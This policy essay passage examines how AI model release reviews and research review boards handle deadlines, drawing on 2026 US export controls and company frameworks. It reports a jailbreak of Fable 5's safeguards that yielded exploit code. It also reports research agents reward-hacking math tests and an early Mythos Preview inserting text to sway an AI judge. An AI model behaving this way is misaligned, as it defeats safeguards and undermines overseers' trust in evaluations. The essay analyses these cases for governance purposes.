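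That is a good argument against an open-ended wait, but Khan didn't propose one. A single extension of fixed length, with written reasons, would allow a busy evaluator more time without giving it a veto. OpenAI's promise of capacity at the start is less reassuring, because an agency that starts with enough staff can lose them later.

Khan's stronger complaint is that CAISI could not block a release. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release a model even if CAISI finished its review on time and warned against it. Disclosure and liability would remain, but as Khan notes, liability does not undo a catastrophe. With CAISI in a purely advisory role, the public loses a warning and the developer loses some useful advice when a deadline is missed. If Congress let CAISI block releases but kept the same default, the government would lose its chance to stop a release beforehand whenever CAISI missed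 a deadline. Overload would then be far more dangerous, and CAISI staff would have even more reason to rush than FDA reviewers near a goal date.

### Anthropic's plan

Eight days after OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic published one arguing that government should be able to block dangerous models (Anthropic, 2026). It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to start using independent evaluators to check their work.

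A government agency would read the resulting reports and could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

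The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer had fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use. Anthropic presents these powers, and ways to limit them, as options for legislators. One limit would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. It could then stop a dangerous model only if the developer or evaluator had reported the danger, or if something had gone wrong with the evaluation.

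The framework sets no time limit for the agency's review. A limit is less necessary than in OpenAI's plan, because the developer would not have to wait for the agency before releasing a model. Most of the framework's deadlines apply to the developer, which would have fifteen days to report a critical safety incident and would have to publish a risk report at least every six months.

OpenAI's plan lets a developer go ahead if the evaluator runs out of time, whereas under Anthropic's third ground for action, a developer whose evaluator had too little time has committed a violation, and the agency could seek to bar its next model. Much of the difference comes from who does the evaluating. OpenAI's evaluator is CAISI, a public office with a queue that no single company controls, so it would be harsh to punish a developer for CAISI's delays. Anthropic's would be an outside organization that the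 developer engages, and the developer can start the work earlier or give the evaluator better access.

But Anthropic doesn't say how much time is enough. An evaluator could keep asking for another month, and a developer facing fines would find it hard to refuse. Developers might also look for an evaluator that asks for very little. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

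That same month, the US government forced Anthropic to shut down its latest models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*. Anthropic disputed the decision but repeated that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process.

Anthropic does suggest one time limit on the government. Under one of its options, the agency would have to sue before imposing any remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could act first, but its measure would end after "a set period" unless a court upheld it. A FRONTIER Act order would also expire, but a member of the Cabinet, rather than a judge, would decide whether to continue it. Anthropic does not say how long the period should be. If it were shorter than a court needs to hear technical evidence, the court could face the overload problem Khan describes,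 and a dangerous model could go back into use because the judge had run out of time.

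## The US pre-release review of AI models in 2026

In June 2026, before Congress had enacted any of these deadlines, the US government held up the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. President Trump had recently signed an order that called for up to thirty days of early government access to such models. This thirty-day period did not limit either delay, because officials used other means.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
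|---|---|
| 21 May | Trump cancels the signing of a draft order with a 90-day access window |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with a 30-day window |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets some organizations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
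| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on Anthropic's models |
| 8 July | Axios reports that GPT-5.6 has the government's go-ahead |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 3 August | The White House says its review framework is complete |

### What the order provides

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave security agencies sixty days to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

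In the same sixty days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered and, if so, give the government access to it. The developer and the government would also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The government would have access to the model for up to thirty days before the developer planned to release it to those partners. The public may have to wait longer, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves, though news reports often describe the period as thirty days before public release.

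The order also doesn't specify what happens if the government is still testing on day 30. Formally, this hardly matters, because the developer needs no permission to release the model. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm WilmerHale's guide, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, concludes that the government has no veto and that developers keep control of their release dates.

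That is a fair reading of the order, but the clause doesn't forbid an agency from restricting a model under another law, and a later section leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. The order also gives developers no rights they could enforce in court, so a company could not sue to hold the government to the thirty days.

*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, said the order was unlikely to change much in practice. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release.

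### Ninety days, thirty or fourteen

The draft order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May would have given the government up to ninety days for pre-release review. The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, and Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned that morning and passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary review could turn into licensing.

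The draft executive order made participation in the review voluntary, as the full text in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* shows. The Next Web was wrong to describe a mandatory ninety-day review, and The Record was wrong to call the ninety days "mandated". The order Trump later signed kept the licensing clause word for word, and the main change was the number of days.

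The Record and The Portland Medium reported that some companies had wanted a much shorter period, such as fourteen days. A company that takes part releases its model later than a rival that doesn't. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted this as a real drawback of the ninety-day window but thought the gain in security was worth it.

They also asked whether CAISI had the resources to review every model that might be waiting, since companies had recently released six in three months. At that rate, CAISI would have about six models under review at any time with ninety-day reviews and about two with thirty-day reviews, but it would have to finish two a month either way to keep up. A shorter window therefore doesn't reduce the reviewers' work, and it leaves them less time to catch up if one model is difficult to review.

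The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thought thirty days was tight. Government testers and the developer may disagree about how serious a weakness is or how to fix it, and a fix takes time to reach users even after they agree.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, share the same underlying system. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers tried to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

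Three days after the release, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a license before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

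Anthropic said the letter did not specify the danger. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration.

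If so, shutting off Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the report, but it named the models it had tested, which makes its claim easier to check. The government's better argument is that a more serious jailbreak might unlock the abilities of Mythos 5. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards.

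On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after weeks of negotiation, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

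The controls thus led to a specific repair, but the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The department might have obtained the same repair while Fable 5 stayed on sale, although Anthropic would then have had less reason to hurry.

The legal basis for the letter was new. The department relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. According to Mayer Brown, the department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing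 among other things that it exceeded the government's authority.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked the company to limit the model to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government has asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), the administration wanted intelligence agencies to be able to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model.

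The preview began on 26 June with about twenty organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported.

OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including those who defend against cyberattacks. According to Techopedia, Lutnick reportedly called Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval. Lutnick had forced a competitor's models off the market that same month, so such a warning would have been hard to ignore even without a legal order.

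CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead. The public launch followed the next day.

A White House official denied that the government had approved the release, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The executive order does not require permission. But OpenAI had limited its launch because officials asked it to, and Axios reported that the wide release came only after further tests and meetings with them. OpenAI's customers waited about two weeks for a decision in which officials clearly played a large part.

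### Why thirty days of access does not limit the delay

The wait for a new model can have three parts: the government's access period, the period when only trusted partners have the model, and any later restriction. The order limits only the access period.

Suppose a developer gives the government access to a model on 1 September and the testers finish on 30 September. Trusted partners then use the model through October, and the public gets it on 1 November. If the Commerce Department sends an export-control letter on 4 November, the government has still kept to its thirty days, but the developer has to withdraw the model and wait again, with no date by which the department must decide.

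The order's framework did not yet exist in June, but finishing it sooner would not have prevented either delay. The wider release of GPT-5.6 was delayed while approved partners had access to the model. Anthropic's models were already on sale when the department used a power the order had left intact.

Mayer Brown's account of the letter to Anthropic mentions no expiry date. If the restriction had been set to expire, like an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have had to justify keeping it. But both delays lasted less than thirty days, so a thirty-day cap would not have shortened either. A duty to give specific written reasons, like the FDA's when it puts a drug trial on hold, might have helped more. Anthropic says it had only verbal evidence from the government on the day it shut down its models.

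Two short delays are also weak evidence that the next one will be short. Anthropic said it had deployed its model to hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI could keep experts in Washington until officials had no more questions. A small company or university laboratory could apply far less pressure and might wait much longer.

Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that, without a settled process, the government would decide on access case by case and overreact when a threat appeared. They blamed the lack of a process on the cancelled signing. But the June restrictions came after Trump had signed the order, so its voluntary process did not prevent the case-by-case decisions they feared.

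### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced it had completed the framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went over the framework with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

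The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments to obtain the rules. Its *Complaint* (2026) relies on the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

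The Next Web argues that classified tests, undisclosed thresholds and a thirty-day preview amount to a gate that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge. Protect Democracy fears favoritism, and says in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the administration has used its regulatory power to make companies compete for favorable treatment and has retaliated against AI companies.

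If a company can decline the review and release its model without consequences, the review is voluntary, even if its rules are secret. Since June, though, any leading developer has had reason to fear an export-control letter. Cooperation doesn't guarantee protection, since Anthropic let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch and still received a letter. WilmerHale also expects that the voluntary terms may appear in government contracts. For the largest developers, the arrangement is probably closer to licensing than the order's wording suggests, but it lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that usually come with a license.

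The administration says the order lets companies share models with strong hacking abilities so that the government can protect critical infrastructure and its own systems. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, the White House said, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," arguing that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

Early access is easier to justify for cyber risk than for many other dangers. If a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software two weeks before criminals can use the model, the hospital can use the delay to repair it. This works only if defenders have the model during those weeks, so limiting a preview to about twenty organizations gives up some of the benefit.

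The government also has good reasons to keep the tests secret. Publishing them could show attackers which weaknesses it knows about and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. Companies also need to know that officials will protect their trade secrets, as the order requires. These reasons don't justify hiding the timetable, because the government could publish when the thirty days begin, what can pause them and what happens when they end without revealing anything about a model or a vulnerability. The FDA publishes its rules on all three for drug trials.

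The secrecy also makes it hard to find out how long reviews now take. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. No public source appears to give the start and end dates of a government review for any model released from September to December 2026. Release dates alone would not show the delay, because a company can give the government access while it finishes its own tests, in which case a thirty-day review might add no delay.

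## How a deadline would work for an AI research review board

A research review board would decide whether an experiment, a training run or a study with users may begin, so it would act earlier than the officials who examine finished AI models. Nobody appears to have proposed a default-to-proceed deadline for an AI ethics or safety board that makes such decisions. The deadline in OpenAI's plan applies only to public release, and the one in Article 60 of the EU AI Act applies only to real-world tests of high-risk systems.

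### How existing reviewers handle time

Under the Common Rule, IRBs should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. An IRB may therefore never see a project on a surveillance algorithm, for example. Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to fill this gap. Researchers who apply for certain grants must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them, and they get no money until the review is complete. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, a faculty panel exchanges comments with the researchers over one to two weeks.

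In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). It asked for a further response on all six large grants and 10 of the 35 smaller seed grants, and it eventually supported every project. In a survey covering 23 of the seed grants, 58% of the lead researchers said the review had influenced their project's design. By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, according to Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2024).

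The ESR takes one to two weeks, which is faster than the typical IRB, but it has an easier job. Its proposals arrive in batches on known dates, and the funder estimates the number in advance so the ESR can recruit a large enough panel. The panel also sees only projects the funder already wants to support. A board that accepted filings all year from any laboratory would have none of these advantages.

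Computing researchers interviewed for *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) said that ethics boards take a long time and often lack expertise in the field, and one project had needed three submissions. Even with a thirty-day deadline for each submission, three in a row could take ninety days.

Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, describes asking a US university's technology office whether a research group could use 25 AI accounts it had been awarded, with only public or unrestricted data. Eighteen days later the office had sent only an automatic ticket, and the university's policy gave no expected response time or way to escalate. This is a single case, reported by the person who was waiting, and a thirty-day deadline would not yet have expired.

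Meta's reviews cover products rather than research, but it has gone further than most in cutting the wait. Reviewers used to have to approve new features before launch. heise online's *Internal documents* reports a plan for AI to handle up to 90% of privacy and integrity reviews, except in the European Union. OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) explains that, under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" listing what it must do before launch. The team then checks its own compliance. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it automates low-risk decisions and keeps human experts for novel or complex ones, although the documents showed it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. An instant decision makes a deadline unnecessary, but a project can still go ahead without a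 human reviewer reading about it.

In February 2026, Anthropic held back an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours of testing before letting staff use it widely as an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision). A team ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. Research leaders had to review the findings first, so the model did not become available automatically when the 24 hours ended.

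The tests found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the most concerning behavior was found only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The short window had encouraged testers to look for the most blatant failures. This behavior was also rare and tended to occur in long working sessions that are hard to simulate, so a few more days of the same tests might also have missed it.

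### A board that receives more than it can read

Suppose a board can read 20 proposals a month and receives 30, of which three are dangerous. Assume for simplicity that it stops every dangerous project whose proposal it reads.

If silence counts as permission after a month, ten projects start unread every month, including one dangerous project on average. If researchers need explicit approval, no dangerous project starts, but the queue grows by ten a month. After a year, 120 proposals are waiting, and a new one will take six months to reach the front. The board reads 240 proposals that year under either rule, and the default determines whether the other 120 run or wait.

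The board could instead look briefly at each proposal on arrival and read the riskiest first. Stanford's panel similarly scores its concern about each project from 1 to 5 and discusses the highest scores first, but its members read each proposal before scoring it. If the board's quick look is enough to rank a dangerous proposal in the top 20 nine times out of ten, the number of dangerous projects that start unread falls from twelve a year to between three and four.

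When projects need explicit approval and the board reads the riskiest proposals first, it refuses dangerous projects promptly, but the safest ones stay at the back of the queue because riskier proposals keep arriving. Good sorting therefore strengthens the case for letting projects proceed if the board misses its deadline, since the board would have approved most of the projects it hasn't read.

If the board also receives 50 small, harmless filings a month, and each takes a fifth as long to read as an ordinary proposal, it has the equivalent of 40 proposals to read but still has time for only 20.

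| Rule and reading order | Dangerous projects that start unread each month | Monthly growth of the queue | Wait for a new proposal after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence permits, order of arrival | 1 | None | Up to 1 month |
| Silence permits, riskiest first | 0.3 | None | Up to 1 month |
| Affirmative approval, order of arrival | 0 | 10 | 6 months |
| Affirmative approval, riskiest first | 0 | 10 | Short for risky projects, indefinite for the safest |
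| Silence permits, order of arrival, small filings added | 1.5 | None | Up to 1 month |
| Affirmative approval, order of arrival, small filings added | 0 | Equivalent of 20 | 12 months |

Reading the riskiest proposals first protects the board from most of this flood of filings, though sorting also takes time. If a quick look takes a twentieth as long as a full reading, sorting 80 filings takes as long as four full readings, which leaves time for 16. That is still enough to read three dangerous proposals, as long as they look dangerous at first glance. A laboratory could get around the sorting by splitting a risky project into pieces that each seem harmless, so the board should treat related filings as a single project.

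A real queue would not grow forever, because some researchers would give up or take their work elsewhere. If the board could read 30 proposals a month, the two rules would give nearly the same result. Paying for ten more readings a month would therefore do more good than changing the default. The extra readings are also the best answer to the overload objection to OpenAI's plan.

### Rules for running the clock

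The deadline needs a short completeness check. The board might have five working days to name any item on a published list that the filing lacks, after which the filing would count as complete. The check should cover only whether each item is there, because permit offices have used broader checks to evade their deadlines. Researchers could still pass this check with evasive answers. In early ESR statements, they often named a possible harm and then argued that it was unlikely, so Stanford changed the form, which now asks how the research design will reduce each risk.

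If the board could stop the clock once, until the researchers reply, it could ask questions without holding a project indefinitely. One stop is probably enough in most cases, since only three of the 35 seed grants at Stanford needed more than one round of revision. But sometimes an answer reveals a new danger, as happened with thalidomide. If the board has already used its stop, it should then object formally and explain what the researchers must show before it will withdraw the objection.

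A reviewer who fears blame could get around the deadline by sending a stock objection letter. Requiring written reasons for every objection would discourage this, but it would also make objecting harder for a reviewer who distrusts a new training method and can't yet say what will go wrong. The board should therefore be able to object that it has too little information, as long as it names the test or data it needs. Reviewers may also be reluctant to criticize colleagues by name. Stanford's panelists write their first comments anonymously and the chairs then handle the correspondence, which is sensible for any small field.

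Objections should follow a project if its researchers apply somewhere else. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) tracked papers that drew ethics concerns at a major machine-learning conference and were later resubmitted. After a rejection, the original reviewers had no further influence, and new reviewers might not notice the same problem. The study recommends that authors disclose earlier concerns when they resubmit. Without such a rule, a researcher could withdraw after an objection and apply again to a busier board, which might miss the deadline and let the project proceed by default.

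If the board hasn't answered by day 30, the case could also go to a named senior official, such as a university's head of research, who would have ten days to decide. The official would have to answer for the delay and would probably have the power to hire more reviewers. This would work well for an occasional lapse. In the backlog example, though, the official would receive ten cases a month, half as many as the whole board can read, and would probably sign most of them unread. The official might also be responsible for keeping the research on schedule, particularly in a company. The rules would still have to specify what happens if the official doesn't answer.

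Finally, the default could depend on the risk. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict controls, would require a license to train any model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. But a new application of a licensed model would be approved automatically if it was substantially similar to one already licensed and added no significant capabilities. The plan gives no deadline for either. Separate defaults let reviewers concentrate on the most dangerous work, but they also give applicants a reason to describe their projects as routine. The board should therefore check a random sample of the low-risk filings and have the power to move any filing to the stricter category.

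### Which work could start on silence

As with drug trials, the default should depend on whether someone can still stop the work and limit the harm if the board misses a danger.

| Work | Effect of stopping it later | Reasonable rule if the board is silent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small model on isolated computers | Ends most of the risk if the researchers delete the model | May start |
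| Studying how people respond to a chatbot | Protects future participants but not those already harmed | May start with a small group, if any required IRB has approved it |
| Running agents with access to the internet or company systems | Depends on what the agents have already done | A senior official decides |
| Releasing model weights or a dangerous method | Almost none once other people have copies | May not go ahead |

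The same project can move from one row to another. Stanford HAI describes a proposal for software that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. While filling in the ESR form, the researchers realized that somebody could use the software to design poisons. If the deadline had passed without a decision, a board could have let them start building the software, because it could still have told them to stop and delete it. It could not have recalled the software after publication. For such a project, the board should allow the research to begin by default but require explicit approval before release.

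One objection is that the second decision comes late, when the researchers have spent a year on the work and will press hard for permission to publish. Bernstein and colleagues argue that ethical review works best at the start, before researchers have settled on their data and methods. The first review should therefore tell them what they will have to show before release. A stricter rule at the start would still be necessary if the model could do serious damage before release, for example by helping someone inside the laboratory attack outside systems.

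A government board in the United States would also face a legal problem, because courts presume that government orders blocking publication in advance are unconstitutional. A university or funder that makes review a condition of its funding would probably have more freedom.

### When agents run experiments in hours

Thirty days is a long time for some AI research. In March 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent try to improve the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, according to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026). At that rate it could run 10,500 experiments during a thirty-day review.

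Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents reached a score of 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. A score of 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. A thirty-day wait would have been six times as long as the agents' whole project, but would add about 8% to a project that takes a year.

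Research as a whole has not sped up that much. In both projects a computer could score the results, so the agents could try an idea and see at once whether it helped. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' best methods to a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 judged the new model well below the company's engineers at AI research and development. Studies with human participants and very large training runs can still take weeks or months, and thirty days remains a reasonable limit for reviewing them.

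When research moves quickly, the board would have to review a whole program of experiments rather than each one. Karpathy's agent followed instructions in a plain text file, which covered what to do, what not to change and when to stop. It could edit only one file, and each experiment had a fixed time limit. A board could read such instructions in an afternoon, check which computers and data the agent could reach, and set a spending limit. The researchers could then run thousands of experiments within those limits, but would need a new review before giving the agent internet access or a much larger model.

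Agents won't always behave as researchers predict in their filing. Wen and colleagues found that their agents cheated in ways nobody had anticipated. On a set of math problems, for instance, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct and used that shortcut instead of solving the research problem. This was harmless in a closed test, but it shows why somebody must read the logs even after the instructions are approved, and why the agents must not be able to alter those logs.

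Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, draw a similar lesson from Anthropic's 24-hour review. They think testing beforehand is necessary but want to rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorization. A board could apply this to research by letting agents work for one week on isolated computers and extending that permission only after someone has checked what they did. If no reviewer responded, the agents could start but would have to stop when the week ended.

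Such checks are difficult for a board that meets once a month and sees only what researchers send it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) favors placing evaluators inside AI companies, because outsiders often can't assess the internal use of models without direct access to the company's systems. An embedded evaluator could look at experiments the day after they run. But the evaluator might come to depend on the company's goodwill, so someone outside the company should keep the power to stop a project.

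### Whether AI can do the reading

AI tools could help a board read more proposals. ADA News' *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI* describes a study in which three AI platforms were effective at identifying problems such as conflicts of interest and vulnerable participants in ten ethics-board cases. Ten cases are too few to show how often the tools would miss rare problems. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) cites several studies in which AI helped with initial screening of protocols, but concludes that complex issues still need human oversight.

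If AI doubles the board's capacity in the backlog example from 20 proposals a month to 40, the board can read all 30 that researchers file. But researchers have the same tools and could file more. At 60 proposals a month, a third would go unread, as before, and at 120, four times the original number, two thirds would. Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold, according to The Decoder, though the company thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. If the board reviewed programs of experiments rather than single experiments, filings would rise more slowly than output.

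Finding reviewers may take longer than reading. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) identifies finding willing reviewers as the main bottleneck in journal peer review. Editors sent an average of 2.7 invitations for each one accepted in 2017, and the first decision took about thirteen weeks. The proposed AI system would send fewer papers to outside reviewers, but its designers decline to promise a fixed turnaround. An AI research board that needs a specialist in biological weapons or computer security could spend most of its thirty days looking for one.

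AI could also sort the proposals. Its accuracy would matter most under a default-to-proceed deadline, because projects it ranked low might start unread. Anthropic has an AI reviewer that checks every proposed change to its code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Research proposals are different from code, but suppose a sorting tool recognized one of the three dangerous proposals each month and ranked the other two at random. About 0.7 dangerous projects would then start unread each month, compared with 1 if the board read in order of arrival. The board would lose this modest gain if members trusted the tool and read the rest less carefully.

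Agents may also try to manipulate an AI reviewer. In a few cases during early internal use, a previous version of Mythos Preview responded to repeated rejections from an AI judge by inserting text meant to sway the judge's decision. Anthropic thought the attempt would fool few models and found no such case with the final version. Still, a board that used AI to screen proposals written by agents would need people to read a random sample of those the AI passed.
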